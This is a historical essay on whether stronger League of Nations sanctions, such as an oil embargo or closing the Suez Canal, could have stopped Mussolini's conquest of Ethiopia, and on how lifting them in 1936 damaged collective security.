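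## Could stronger sanctions have stopped Mussolini?

The League probably could not have saved Ethiopia by adding oil to its list of banned exports, though many writers have argued that it could. The most detailed economic study of the question found that an oil embargo needed American help to do Italy serious harm. Even with that help, the Italian army probably had enough fuel to finish the war. Closing the Suez Canal was more likely to stop the invasion, but it would have risked war with Italy.

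### The claim that oil would have decided the war

Frank Walters, a former League official, made the case for an oil embargo in his 1952 history of the League. He wrote that the Italians were using aircraft, tanks and lorries against men who moved on foot, and that without oil they "would have had no choice but to retreat". Ristuccia, who quotes this passage, found almost the same sentence in a 1983 book on sanctions by Daoudi and Dajani.

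Mussolini apparently thought stronger sanctions could have stopped him. Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, recalled Mussolini telling Hitler in 1938 that an oil sanction would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The historian Aram Mattioli, who relies on this remark, writes "eight days", a common German expression for a week. Indra is more cautious because nobody knows how seriously Mussolini meant the remark.

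There are good reasons to treat the story with caution. The English edition of the memoir, *Hitler's interpreter* (Schmidt, 1951), appeared thirteen years after the conversation. Mussolini was also talking to a fellow dictator, and the story made him look daring and the League foolish. It can't have been literally true, because the League's oil experts thought Italy had at least two and a half months' supply in store. He may have meant that his resolve would have failed long before the oil ran out.

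### Kindleberger's mistake

The American economist Charles Kindleberger used the same episode to argue that sanctions usually fail. In *Power and Money* (1970), he wrote that the League had applied oil sanctions to Italy in 1936. He said that the big American companies stopped selling to Italy at their government's request, which raised the price of oil there, and that many small companies then hired tankers and supplied the Italian army at a good profit.

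The League never applied an oil sanction, so Kindleberger's account of how one failed cannot be right. Ristuccia, who points out the mistake, adds that Kindleberger gave no sources for the prices or for what the companies did.

Kindleberger was right that a higher price would have attracted sellers. American oil shipments to Italy rose about fivefold in late 1935 even without an embargo. Ristuccia thinks competition would then have brought the price down as more American companies joined the trade.

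### Could Italy have managed without League coal?

In a 1997 working paper, Ristuccia tried to work out what a ban on coal and crude oil would have done. In his scenario, the ban runs alongside the other trade sanctions, from 18 November 1935 until the following summer. Every country joins except Germany and the United States. Germany sells Italy no more coal than it really did, and the United States keeps its oil exports at "peacetime" levels.

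These assumptions were generous to the League, but Ristuccia also assumed that Italy already had enough men and supplies to win the war whatever happened to its trade. His calculations therefore show only whether Italian industry, and not the army, could have survived an embargo.

For coal, he took Italy's 1935 supply, subtracted what the state railways had put into storage and added 5 per cent in case industry grew. He estimated that about 78 per cent of a year's demand fell in the eight months from November to June, which included the winter.

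| Coal, November 1935 to June 1936 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Demand from industry and transport | 6.4 |
| Other demand, mostly heating | 4.7 |
| **Total demand** (rounded separately) | **11.0** |
| State railways' stocks | 2.9 |
| Italian mines | 1.0 |
| Imports from Germany | 4.7 |
| **Total supply** | **8.6** |
| **Gap** | **2.4** |

The gap was 22 per cent of demand. If every user had lost the same share, Ristuccia thinks the economy would have collapsed. But the government could have supplied industry in full and still had 2.2 million tonnes left for everyone else, a little under half of what they normally used. He thinks a cut that deep was too much to ask "even for a dictatorship", but that the regime could have cut non-industrial use by a third, which would have reduced the gap to 0.9 million tonnes.

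Some of the remaining savings were already under way. On 30 August 1935 Mussolini banned the construction of new buildings, and the index of construction activity fell from an average of 162 that year to 92 in 1936. Ristuccia credits the ban with saving about a million tonnes of coal, much of which would have been used to make cement, tiles and glass. Italy could also have tried to buy the missing 0.9 million tonnes from Germany. Even a premium of 100 lire a tonne would have added only 90 million lire to its costs, less than the Bank of Italy was losing in a week at the end of 1935.

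Ristuccia also left out private companies' stocks, which the trade official Felice Guarneri remembered as enough for about six months. Ristuccia's conclusion that Italy could have coped until November 1936 therefore seems fairly safe, as long as Germany kept selling coal, since German coal made up more than half of the supply in his calculation.

### The crude oil model

Ristuccia used monthly figures from 1930 to 1935 to estimate how Italy's crude oil imports depended on industrial output, wages, prices and other factors. He then used the resulting equation to predict how much crude Italian industry would have needed from March 1936, when he expected its stocks to run out.

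| Month in 1936 | Predicted need (tonnes) | Need if crude doubled in price relative to wages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 22,940 | 11,255 |
| April | 8,400 | 5,109 |
| May | 31,656 | 23,104 |
| June | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 15,749 | 9,867 |

If the United States had supplied 11,415 tonnes of oil a month, Italy would have had 72 per cent of what it needed, and Ristuccia concluded that industrial output would have fallen by 28 per cent. But the Italian government controlled oil imports and could set wages. By doubling the price of crude relative to wages, it could have reduced demand enough to keep output almost unchanged, with a slight fall in May.

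But Ristuccia expected industrial output to fall by 80 per cent if the United States supplied only about 2,000 tonnes a month.

Either quantity could be called "peacetime" exports. The lower was the average for January 1930 to October 1935. The higher was the most Italy had received from the United States in any month since the beginning of 1929. It arrived in August 1934, the only month in the year to June 1935 for which Italian trade statistics recorded any American crude. The United States could therefore have promised to keep exports at normal levels and still sent Italy almost six times the average.

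The model itself is fragile. It predicts that Italy would have needed more than 31,000 tonnes of crude in May and none in June, which is hardly believable. The equation has sixteen explanatory variables but is fitted to only 67 months of data. It predicts changes from one month to the next, so an error in one month carries over into later ones.

The zero for June makes Italy look less vulnerable than it was. Without that month, the average need is about 21,000 tonnes, and the higher American figure covers only 54 per cent of it instead of 72. After the price increase, that figure covers 87 per cent of the need, so output would have fallen noticeably even with generous American supplies.

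Ristuccia also assumed that output would fall in proportion to the shortage of crude, which makes Italy look more vulnerable than it was. Italy's recorded crude imports in 1935 were only 220,000 tonnes, while the League's experts put its total oil purchases at about 3.8 million. The import records left out some oil for ships and free ports, so crude's real share was probably somewhat higher. But Italian factories got most of their energy from other sources, and about 92 per cent of Italy's electricity came from water power. A shortage of crude would have hurt, but it is hard to see how it could have shut down four-fifths of Italian industry.

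### Why Ristuccia changed his conclusion

In 1997, Ristuccia concluded that a crude oil embargo by the League alone would have failed, and that American "peacetime" supplies might have been enough to defeat it. In a revised study, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), he concluded that an oil embargo could have succeeded with "only a limited collaboration by the United States", which would have had to keep its exports of each banned product at peacetime levels.

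The revised study also covered fuel oil and oil residues, the heavy material left after refining. Some refineries broke these residues down into lighter products such as petrol, so Italy could not easily do without them.

The oil experts' report, which Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs reprints, helps to explain why this made such a difference. Between 1931 and 1934 the United States supplied about a fifth of Italy's crude but less than a tenth of its fuel oil. Fuel oil made up more than 1.75 million of the 2.5 million tons of oil that Italy imported in an average year between 1932 and 1934. If League members had stopped selling fuel oil and the United States had kept its sales at their old level, Italy would have lost most of its fuel oil imports.

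This brought Ristuccia close to the experts' conclusion of February 1936. In both versions of his study, the result depends on the United States, but in the later one the United States has to do less.

Indra reports that Bruce Strang, who has written the fullest account of the oil decision, objects that Washington had no legal power to provide even this limited help. The objection is strong, given how little Roosevelt's appeal to exporters had achieved. Ristuccia wrote in 1997 that he believed Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to join in, but he called this a personal opinion.

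Venezuela, a League member, was another possible gap. *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State* reports that the experts saw no technical reason why Venezuela could not send its crude straight to Italy for refining. Gilbert, the American consul, understood that the experts' draft had mentioned Venezuela's failure to apply two of the existing sanctions, but that they removed this after the Venezuelan representative objected.

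### How long would the army's fuel have lasted?

Walters was writing about the army in East Africa, which used surprisingly little of Italy's oil. The experts estimated that the army burned 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month, while the whole country used about 290,000. They estimated that Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tons in stock at the end of 1935.

If Italy had imported no oil from 1 January 1936 and kept all its stocks for the war, they would have lasted at least 23 months (700,000 tons at 30,000 tons a month) and perhaps 40 (800,000 tons at 20,000 tons a month). Italian troops took Addis Ababa four months after that date, by which time they would have used between 80,000 and 120,000 tons.

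Italy could not have kept all its oil for the army, because it also had a navy to fuel and an economy to run, but the army needed far less than the whole supply.

| How Italy uses its stocks from 1 January 1936, with no imports | Use per month (tons) | How long 700,000–800,000 tons last |
|---|---|---|
| No rationing | 290,000 | About 2½ months |
| War needs in full, all other use cut by half | 160,000 | 4 to 5 months |
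| War needs only, at the higher estimate | 30,000 | 23 to 27 months |
| War needs only, at the lower estimate | 20,000 | 35 to 40 months |

Halving all other use would therefore have been just enough to make Italy's oil last until the end of the war, even if every country had stopped selling it oil on New Year's Day. The cut would have been painful, but Italians were already driving less. In 1936, payments of the annual vehicle tax fell by 12.7 per cent for lorries and 8.8 per cent for cars.

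The estimates of Italy's stocks were rough. On 8 February, a few days before the experts finished, Gilbert reported that they were assuming stocks of only 500,000 tons and yearly consumption of 2 to 2.5 million. Both figures later rose, so the estimate of how long Italy could last hardly changed. Italians in Rome claimed, according to Papers Past, that the experts had greatly exaggerated the army's consumption and that the stocks would last until the end of the campaign. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the experts' own figures also suggested that the stocks could last that long.

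The total also combines different kinds of oil. Lorries and aircraft needed petrol, but most of Italy's oil was fuel oil, so the army could have run short of petrol while other fuel remained. Mussolini might also have wanted to keep a large reserve for his navy in case of war with Britain. These problems could have forced him to ration sooner, but are unlikely to have stopped his army within four months.

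### What historians have concluded

George Baer, in a 1973 study that Indra summarises, thought the League's collective action worked for about half a year but could not have lasted. Members had joined the sanctions for different reasons, and the League had no power to make them continue. If Baer is right, stronger sanctions might have broken up the coalition sooner, because they would have required more of already reluctant governments.

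Strang thinks that Italy was vulnerable to an oil cutoff, but that League members controlled too little of the world's supply to impose one. He accepts that an effective oil embargo might have worked faster than the boycott of Italian goods, which he thinks needed about a year to work. Mattioli is much harsher on the League and believes it never intended to protect Ethiopia. But his confidence that an oil embargo would have stopped the war rests heavily on Mussolini's remark to Hitler, which is weaker evidence than the figures for oil stocks.

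According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Steven Morewood warns in his book on the defence of Egypt that the view of Italy's armed forces as weak comes from hindsight. British commanders in 1935 had not yet seen them perform badly in the Second World War. But Morewood and Mallett (2015), in *The Political and Strategic Dynamics of the Italo-Ethiopian Crisis, 1932-1936*, call Britain the dominant power in the Mediterranean and ask why it responded "so feebly". The lack of hindsight makes British caution easier to understand, but Cabinet ministers at the time expected to win a war with Italy.

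According to Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023), Nicholas Mulder notes that the League did not give Ethiopia the material help it needed to keep fighting. The sanctions allowed members to sell Ethiopia arms, but it had hardly any money to buy them. Loans or free weapons would not have needed American consent, and they would have made the conquest slower and more expensive. They might have helped Ethiopia more than a League oil embargo, although Ethiopian troops would still have had little protection from Italian aircraft and mustard gas.

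### The case for closing the canal

On supply grounds, the case for closing the Suez Canal is much stronger than the case for an oil embargo. Italy's army in East Africa depended on the canal, and according to the British official war history on ibiblio, Mussolini took a great risk by fighting a war in a place he could reach only by sea.

Britain might also have been able to block the longer route around Africa. The Manawatu Times' *Can Suez Canal Be Closed?* (1935) reported a suggestion that Italian supply ships could be stopped at the Straits of Gibraltar. All of Italy's home ports are on the Mediterranean, so British warships at Gibraltar and Suez could have cut off Italy's army in East Africa almost completely, and American companies could not have provided another route.

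*Together We Learn* concludes that closing the Suez Canal "would almost certainly have brought the invasion to a halt", and quotes Roosevelt's similar opinion. Even Ristuccia, who thinks Italy had enough supplies to win the war whatever other countries did short of using force, says closing the canal was probably an exception. He also cites the historian E. M. Robertson, who says the Admiralty believed that a blockade combined with closing the canal would force Italy to submit.

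"Almost certainly" is still a little too confident, because Italy had been shipping men and equipment since January 1935, and an army with months of supplies might have tried to win before they ran out. But half a million people would have needed food as well as ammunition, so they could not have kept fighting indefinitely with the sea route closed. Closing the canal, if Britain had been willing to enforce it, was probably the only measure that could have defeated the invasion without an army in Ethiopia.

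### What would Mussolini have done?

Historians disagree about how much oil the Americans would have sold, how far Italy could have cut its consumption and how long its stocks would have lasted. Better economic records could in principle settle these questions, but they could not establish whether a shortage would have made Mussolini withdraw, negotiate or attack, because that depended on his will. Ristuccia addressed both issues for coal by calculating the shortage, then judging that Italian living standards would probably not have fallen far enough to make the regime back down.

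Evidence suggests that Mussolini feared an oil sanction. His League delegate, Baron Aloisi, later admitted that he had been "extremely nervous" about it, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. At the end of November 1935, Mussolini warned Laval that Italy would regard it as "an unfriendly act". In early February, Papers Past's *At Early Date* reported that Italy would call up more than a million conscripts if the League banned oil. Later that month, the Italian ambassadors in Paris and London both warned that Italy would not let Geneva put its armies at risk, according to The Press' *Italy Sounds a Warning* (1936).

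These warnings could mean that Mussolini was frightened enough to give way, or that he meant what he said and was ready to fight. Threats were easy to make and gave Britain and France a reason to delay, so they are weak evidence of what he would have done. Aloisi's admission is better evidence, because the Italian government gained nothing from it at the time. It suggests that Mussolini thought an oil sanction would do real harm, but it does not show that he would have given up the war to avoid one.

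Mussolini had already ignored the threat of sanctions. An article on History News Network describes his invasion as the first time in modern history that such a threat failed to deter an aggressor. By early 1936 his army was winning, and withdrawing would have humiliated him far more than cancelling the invasion the previous summer would have.

The governments applying the sanctions did not want to test how Mussolini would react to serious pressure. The American diplomat Hugh Wilson recalled hearing "time and again" that sanctions must not make Italy desperate enough to attack the countries imposing them (Together We Learn). This caution was a sensible way to avoid a European war, but it ruled out closing the Suez Canal, the measure most likely to save Ethiopia.

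## Slow sanctions against fast conquest

The sanctions on Italy needed about a year to exhaust its reserves, but the Italian army took Addis Ababa in seven months. League members could then no longer prevent the conquest and would have had to make Mussolini give it up, which is usually much harder.

### The fait accompli

In a fait accompli, a state seizes something quickly, so its opponents must reverse the gain rather than prevent it. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) explains how the political scientist Dan Altman distinguishes this from other ways of taking territory. A robber who wants a wallet can kill the owner and take it (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the owner hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the owner will let the matter drop (a fait accompli).

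Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state give up territory. Of the 112 seizures, 28 were immediate attempts by victims to retake their land. In two-thirds of the other 84, the victim made no such attempt.

Most of the gap between seizures and threats comes from the period since 1945, when Altman found 82 seizures and two successful threats. That leaves 30 seizures and 11 successful threats for the earlier years, so threats were a fairly common way to gain territory in the League's time. His figures also leave out failed threats, so they cannot show which method was more likely to work.

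Dan Altman thinks a fait accompli can win only limited territory, because a state that loses too much will fight. His book *Taking Territory*, described in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, whereas now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid war.

By this definition Italy conquered Ethiopia by brute force, since the Ethiopians fought for seven months. But for Britain and France the conquest was a fait accompli, because they could tolerate the loss of Ethiopia and by May 1936 had to decide whether to challenge a largely complete conquest. The first Japanese seizures in Manchuria fit Altman's definition better, because the Kwantung Army took several strategic points within days and the main Chinese forces mostly retreated. Altman also finds that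 military officers' ambitions often lead to such seizures, as they did at Mukden.

### Why it is hard to take a gain back

Before a seizure, the attacker has to decide whether to start a fight, but afterwards that decision falls to its opponents, because the attacker already has what it wants and can stay. A government can also drop an invasion plan fairly quietly, but it can't quietly withdraw from a province it has just celebrated winning.

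The victim's army may also be gone by then, so outsiders would have nobody to supply. A threat that deters an attack costs very little because nobody has to carry it out, whereas countries that impose sanctions to reverse a conquest lose trade every month.

Altman warns, in slides published by the American research company NSI (2018), that clearly stating what a government will defend is "no panacea". He thinks the best deterrent is often a tripwire, a small force stationed where an attacker cannot take the territory without fighting it, as the Western garrisons were in West Berlin. He admits that sending such a force can be provocative and may not be worth the risk.

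Article 10 of the Covenant was clear, but no League member had a garrison in Ethiopia to back it up. The foreign troops in Shanghai in 1932 were the nearest thing to a tripwire in either crisis, although they were there to protect foreign residents and businesses.

### How long everything took

| Crisis | Event | Date | Days since the crisis began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria | Explosion at Mukden | 18 September 1931 | 0 |
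| Manchuria | Proclamation of Manchukuo | 1 March 1932 | 165 |
| Manchuria | League inquiry reaches Manchuria | 20 April 1932 | 215 |
| Manchuria | Assembly's verdict | 24 February 1933 | 525 |
| Ethiopia | Italian invasion | 3 October 1935 | 0 |
| Ethiopia | Council's verdict | 7 October 1935 | 4 |
| Ethiopia | Trade sanctions begin | 18 November 1935 | 46 |
| Ethiopia | Britain supports an oil embargo in Geneva | 2 March 1936 | 151 |
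| Ethiopia | Fall of Addis Ababa | 5 May 1936 | 215 |
| Rhineland | German troops enter | 7 March 1936 | 0 |

The League took 525 days to reach a verdict on Japan's invasion of Manchuria, but only four to reach one on Italy's invasion of Ethiopia. An inquiry sent to Ethiopia at the pace of the Lytton Commission in Manchuria would have arrived on the day Addis Ababa fell.

In Ethiopia the delay came mostly from the measures themselves. Sanctions began 46 days into the war, and the capital did not fall until 169 days after that. According to Ristuccia, governments expected the war to last more than a year, so they thought they could start with limited sanctions and strengthen them later. The forecast was reasonable in the autumn of 1935, when the Italian advance stalled after the capture of Adwa and Mussolini replaced his commander. But the new commander, Pietro Badoglio, broke up three large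 Ethiopian armies totalling some 150,000 men, and by the end of March he had defeated the second line as well.

The League also lost time before the war. Ethiopia made its second appeal on 17 March 1935, 200 days before the invasion. Italy was openly sending troops to East Africa, but Article 16 did not apply until a member had gone to war. Mulder (2022) argues in the *New Statesman* article *The economic weapon* that a serious threat at this stage would have included a trade and financial embargo and the closure of the Suez Canal.

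### When an oil embargo would have taken effect

The League's experts estimated that an oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective, even if every country joined. An embargo that started with the other trade sanctions on 18 November would have been fully effective by late February or early March, at least two months before Addis Ababa fell. One that started on 2 March, when Eden announced British support, would not have been fully effective until June.

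To be fully effective by 5 May, an embargo would have had to start between about 20 January and 5 February. The Committee of Eighteen asked for the experts' study on 22 January. On 12 February, about a week after the latest of those start dates, the experts finished estimating how long an embargo would take to work.

Oil sanctions might have been possible from November. The British Cabinet had approved them in principle on 9 October, and Ristuccia notes that governments quickly passed the laws for the other trade bans. But the experts based their estimate on Italy's stocks at the end of January, so the November calculation is rough, and it also assumes American participation. The Italian army needed so little of the country's oil that even an effective embargo might not have stopped it. An earlier start would at least have put Italy under pressure during the war.

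### The Rhineland

On 7 March 1936, five days after Eden's announcement, Hitler renounced the Locarno treaty and sent troops into the Rhineland. The Rhineland was German territory, but the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping forces there. The League had no chance to deliberate before the soldiers arrived.

Article 16 was little use against Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland. Germany had left the League, had not gone to war and had not taken anyone else's land. To reverse the move by force, France would have had to send its army into Germany, and many people would have seen France as the attacker. The League took only four days to reach its verdict on Italy, but even that would have been too slow to prevent the occupation.

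The Rhineland crisis also exposed a weakness in the sanctions on Italy. They needed a year to work, and other events during that year could undermine them. Britain and France now had a more urgent reason to want Italy's help.

### Gradual or sudden pressure?

The major powers in the 1930s officially favoured gradual sanctions. Ristuccia explains that limited measures were supposed to give the aggressor time to reconsider and to spare the countries imposing them unnecessary losses. A total embargo would not be needed if mild sanctions could stop the war. Holding back its strongest measure also lets a government keep threatening to use it.

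Some of the reasons for the slow sanctions were less respectable. The historian E. M. Robertson, whom Ristuccia quotes, says that Hoare and Laval agreed to apply sanctions only "cautiously and in stages". He adds that both men admired Mussolini and feared that his fall would bring the Communists to power in Italy. According to Mulder, one British official said the aim was to make sure that Mussolini "pays through the nose", a weaker aim than making him stop.

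By the time Ristuccia wrote in 1997, the usual advice was instead to impose sanctions suddenly and do as much damage as possible from the start. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued that a country loses most when trade first stops, and less once it has reorganised its economy. Politicians also tend to worry about immediate losses. The economist Bruno Frey added that delay gives the target time to adapt and gives businesses in the sanctioning countries time to organise against the policy. Meanwhile, each member is increasingly tempted to cheat, because it can sell banned goods at a high price and buy the target's exports cheaply.

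The Italian case supports much of this advice. Italy stockpiled coal and oil before and during the sanctions, and its recorded gold losses were heaviest at the beginning. Mussolini used the extra time to win the war, and there is little sign that he reconsidered. But it is doubtful that fifty governments would have agreed to a sudden, much harsher embargo, which would also have raised the risk of an Italian attack.

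In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch imposed an oil embargo on Japan, something the League had never managed to do to Italy. Mulder describes how this happened in the ChinaTalk interview *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*. Roosevelt had been increasing the pressure since 1938, at first by asking American companies to limit sales voluntarily. In July 1941 he imposed much tougher restrictions. While he was away meeting Churchill in August, his officials Dean Acheson and Henry Morgenthau tightened them further, cutting off Japan's oil and freezing its foreign assets in a way that was hard to undo. Japan, which had almost no oil of its own and had failed to get a deal with the Dutch East Indies, attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

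The previous summer, Britain and the United States had held back oil from Franco's Spain. Mulder thinks this worked very well, and that its success made the Americans too relaxed about trying the same thing on Japan. The sanctions on Spain were small and lasted only a few weeks. Franco had not joined the war, so he could satisfy the Allies by staying out. Japan would have had to give up conquests it had been fighting over for years.

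These two cases suggest that pressure can be applied suddenly and still be temporary, and that the target needs an acceptable way to end it. The League's gradual sanctions were supposed to leave Mussolini a way out, but the Hoare–Laval plan offered him territory in return for stopping, and the delays in imposing oil sanctions made it safer for him to continue the war.

### Did sanctions make the aggressors hurry?

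Mulder argues that the threat of blockade made Germany, Italy and Japan more aggressive. They depended on imported raw materials and expected Britain and its partners to cut these off in a crisis, so they tried to become self-sufficient, partly by conquering territory that had those materials. Each conquest made further sanctions more likely. In *The Economic Weapon*, an admiring review of Mulder's book, his friend Tooze quotes him as concluding that economic pressure "meant to restrain aggressive expansion, now began to accelerate it".

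The best evidence comes from German planning. In early December 1935, a few weeks after the trade sanctions on Italy began, the Reich Defence Council met to discuss military preparations. Mulder told ChinaTalk that its members, who included the central bank's president and senior generals, wanted to study what was happening to Italy and make Germany able to withstand a blockade. In 1936 Hitler's government launched its Four Year Plan, under Hermann Göring, to make Germany independent of foreign fuel within eighteen months and ready for a war of conquest within four years. The chemical company IG Farben received huge subsidies to turn coal into oil and also sent people to help Japan do the same.

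Fear of a blockade also gave these governments a reason to win quickly. Harrison (2023), in *Nicholas Mulder, The Economic Weapon*, accepts that this fear influenced the timing and opening battles of the Second World War, because the aggressors sought short campaigns and territory with food and fuel. He criticises Mulder for not properly separating the effects of the First World War blockade from those of the fighting. But Hitler's belief that the blockade had worked matters more for this argument than how well it actually had. Schaefer, Coates and colleagues (2022) recount in *Book Forum* that Hitler reportedly told a Swiss diplomat he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again.

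It is much harder to show that sanctions caused the aggression. Japan invaded Manchuria before the League had imposed sanctions on anyone, and German fears of a blockade went back to the First World War. In *Author's Response*, Mulder himself connects Nazi plans for a self-sufficient Europe with older German ideas about a central European economic bloc. He also told ChinaTalk that a war with Nazi Germany was probably inevitable to some degree, though he thinks Italy and Japan might have chosen differently. The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* puts his argument more strongly, summarising the book as saying that the threat of sanctions "all but compelled" these powers to seek self-sufficiency and conquest.

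Italy fits the theory less well than Germany does. Mussolini told parliament in May 1934 that Italy would always need to import liquid fuel unless someone proved otherwise. Ethiopia could not end that dependence, and Ristuccia notes that Italian imports of coal and oil rose during the self-sufficiency campaign that followed the sanctions.

In Persuasion's *Economic Warfare*, the historian Chris Miller objects that the Western powers were too weak with the fascist states. He argues that breaking Italy in the mid-1930s would have removed one future enemy and warned the others. He agrees that fear of sanctions encouraged conquest, but thinks the aggressors' ideologies already favored it. This seems right to me for Germany, where fear of a blockade probably affected when and how Hitler fought more than whether he did. The League's sanctions were perhaps the worst combination, alarming enough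 to make other governments prepare for a blockade but too slow to save Ethiopia.

Mulder would rather the League had helped Ethiopia than sanctioned Italy, because aid would not have given Germany another example of a country losing its imports. John Maynard Keynes argued that large-scale financial support would "revolutionise the effectiveness of Ethiopian defence". The League had considered a fund that would automatically lend money to any country under attack, but never put it into operation. Miller doubts that this kind of aid would have saved Poland in 1939.

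## The end of sanctions and the loss of credibility

League members kept their trade sanctions on Italy for 240 days, from 18 November 1935 to 15 July 1936. Italy held the Ethiopian capital for the last ten weeks of that period. Members lifted the sanctions without getting anything in return. They hoped Italy would come back to the League and help against Germany, but it did neither. According to many accounts, Hitler also learned from this retreat to ignore Western threats. There is some evidence for that, but much better evidence that the retreat changed the policies of the League's smaller members.

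### Chamberlain's speech

Haile Selassie left his country on 2 May 1936, three days before the Italians took Addis Ababa. According to the Swiss National Museum's *Haile Selassie let down by the League of Nations* (2026), he travelled through the Suez Canal to Jerusalem and then to London. Italy never controlled the whole of Ethiopia, and resistance continued, but no foreign government was prepared to send an army. On 12 May the League Council saw no reason to change the sanctions and put the question off until mid-June.

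On 10 June, before the Cabinet had announced any decision on sanctions, Neville Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, spoke to about four hundred Conservatives at a dinner of the 1900 Club. Cecil had been claiming that sanctions could still preserve Ethiopia's independence. According to the newspaper report *Failure of Sanctions*, Chamberlain called this "the very midsummer of madness" and said members had given the League a task beyond its powers. When MPs questioned Baldwin, he told them that ministers had reached no conclusions but that he had no complaint about the speech (*Chancellor's View of Sanctions*).

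Chamberlain also said that sanctions had been tried and had failed. The historian F. L. W. Wood objected, in a New Zealand lecture reported in *Statement Condemned*, that nobody had really tried them. If Chamberlain was right, the League should stop relying on economic pressure, but if Wood was right, governments had held back the measures that mattered and should use them sooner next time.

### The arguments for and against lifting sanctions

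Eden announced the government's decision to the Commons on 18 June. Hansard records him admitting that sanctions had not achieved their purpose, partly because military experts in most countries had expected a much longer war. He argued that only an outside army could now restore Ethiopia, and that sending one would mean war in the Mediterranean, which no government wanted. If members kept up sanctions without an achievable purpose, he expected the coalition to fall apart within weeks, which would embarrass the League more than ending them in an orderly way. He also wanted the League to settle the matter so that it could turn to its own future, and he spent much of his speech on Germany.

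Some governments were indeed impatient. Ecuador had already declared that the sanctions were no longer justified. Haiti withdrew from them on 23 June, and three days later Poland told the Council that it was ending its measures. Poland argued that sanctions were meant to stop a war, and that continuing them afterwards would be a punishment, which Article 16 did not provide for. But Haiti and Poland acted only after Eden's speech, so Britain helped cause the collapse he was predicting.

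Arthur Greenwood, whom *Angry Scenes* identifies as the Labour speaker who followed Eden, complained that Eden had not said a word against Italy's use of poison gas. He thought economic sanctions, properly applied, could force any nation to submit. He also reminded the House of Chamberlain's warning in October 1935 that every weak nation would arm and look for an alliance with its strongest neighbour if the League gave up its functions. Greenwood asked whether anyone could believe Britain's word again.

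Italy's finances gave some support to the case for keeping sanctions. The Bank of Italy's gold reserves were still falling, and Italy now had to pay for an army of occupation. The lira's devaluation in October suggests that its finances were under real strain. Had sanctions continued, Italy would have had to pay for that army while most of its usual customers refused its goods, and other governments would have seen that a conquest could go on costing money after the fighting stopped.

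But the punishment would have been slow. At the rate it was falling by the summer of 1936, Italy's gold would have lasted more than another year and a half, and the policy would have hurt Yugoslav farmers and British coal miners too. I doubt that fifty governments would have kept it up that long to recover a country most of them had never traded with.

Lifting the sanctions without getting anything in return is harder to defend. According to an American telegram published by the State Department, Baldwin had asked Labour's leaders to support a common policy, but they would agree to end sanctions only if Britain also called for Italy's expulsion from the League. Mussolini would probably have refused any serious concession, but League members could have asked for one before giving up their only means of pressure.

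### Haile Selassie in Geneva

Argentina asked for the Assembly to meet because it wanted every member to take a position. Representatives of fifty states gathered on 30 June. The president first read out a note from the Italian government, which called the occupation "a sacred mission of civilisation" and offered to co-operate with the League once members removed the "obstacles" to doing so.

When Haile Selassie began to speak, Italian journalists in the gallery shouted and blew whistles they had brought, according to Swissinfo. He spoke in Amharic, which none of the delegates understood, so they listened to a translation. He devoted much of the speech to evidence of Italian gas attacks. He said that from the end of January, groups of nine, fifteen or eighteen aircraft had sprayed mustard gas over soldiers, villagers, cattle, rivers and pastures, and that tens of thousands of people had fallen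 victim to it.

He then turned to the claim that sanctions had failed. The English text of his address, *Appeal to The League of Nations* (Haile Selassie, 1936), calls the sanctions intentionally inadequate and blames "the refusal to stop an aggressor" rather than any impossibility of stopping one. He said he had never expected other countries to shed their soldiers' blood for Ethiopia and had asked only for money to buy arms. The League had refused, although it had given financial help in peacetime to two countries (he almost certainly meant Austria and Hungary) that would not apply sanctions to Italy.

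Haile Selassie also said that he had trusted the treaties and made no preparations for war until 1935. If so, the League's guarantee had done Ethiopia some harm. The Portuguese delegate, Monteiro, made the point more generally, telling the Assembly that vague promises created "an illusion of solidarity" and encouraged a victim to overrate its chances, according to the League's monthly summary. He concluded that only military sanctions could guarantee collective security, and that governments were not yet willing to fight for the independence of others. He wanted the League to promise less and keep the promises it made.

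The French Prime Minister, Léon Blum, drew the opposite conclusion. He blamed the "tardy, uncertain and confused application" of the Covenant and wanted to strengthen its obligations. South Africa's delegate, Charles te Water, was one of the few who protested against lifting sanctions. He said the great powers could act but were refusing to make the necessary sacrifices.

On 4 July the Assembly declared that it remained attached to the Covenant, invited proposals for applying it better, and recommended an end to sanctions. Ethiopia asked for a loan to keep fighting. Only Ethiopia voted for the loan, while 23 members voted against it and 25 abstained. The Co-ordination Committee then proposed ending sanctions on 15 July.

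### The small states leave Article 16

On 1 July, while the Assembly was still debating, the foreign ministers of Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland issued a statement. Historians often call these countries the former neutrals because they had stayed out of the First World War (Finland was then part of Russia). The statement stopped short of renouncing Article 16, though it is sometimes described as doing so. According to a summary in *Le Nord* (1939), a Nordic journal, the ministers doubted whether the conditions under which they had accepted their obligations still existed. They said that members could not apply some articles and ignore others, especially the one on disarmament, and that their governments would have to take this into account if asked to impose sanctions again.

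Norway's foreign minister, Halvdan Koht, told the Assembly that these countries did not want to remove Article 16. They wanted members to apply the rest of the Covenant properly, so that sanctions would either work or become unnecessary. Some people in these countries had gone further even before the war. The article in *Le Nord* had argued in July 1935 that small states would be safer if the Covenant did not oblige members to impose sanctions.

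Two years later their governments largely agreed with him. Switzerland, which the League had excused from military but not economic sanctions in 1920, acted first. In May 1938, two months after Germany annexed Austria and so came to border Switzerland on another side, the Council accepted that the Swiss would take no further part in either kind. On 27 May the five Nordic states signed the *Declaration Between Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden* (1938), which set out common rules of neutrality and updated a text from 1912. Neutrality meant treating both sides in a war alike, which conflicted with members' duty under Article 16 to take the victim's side.

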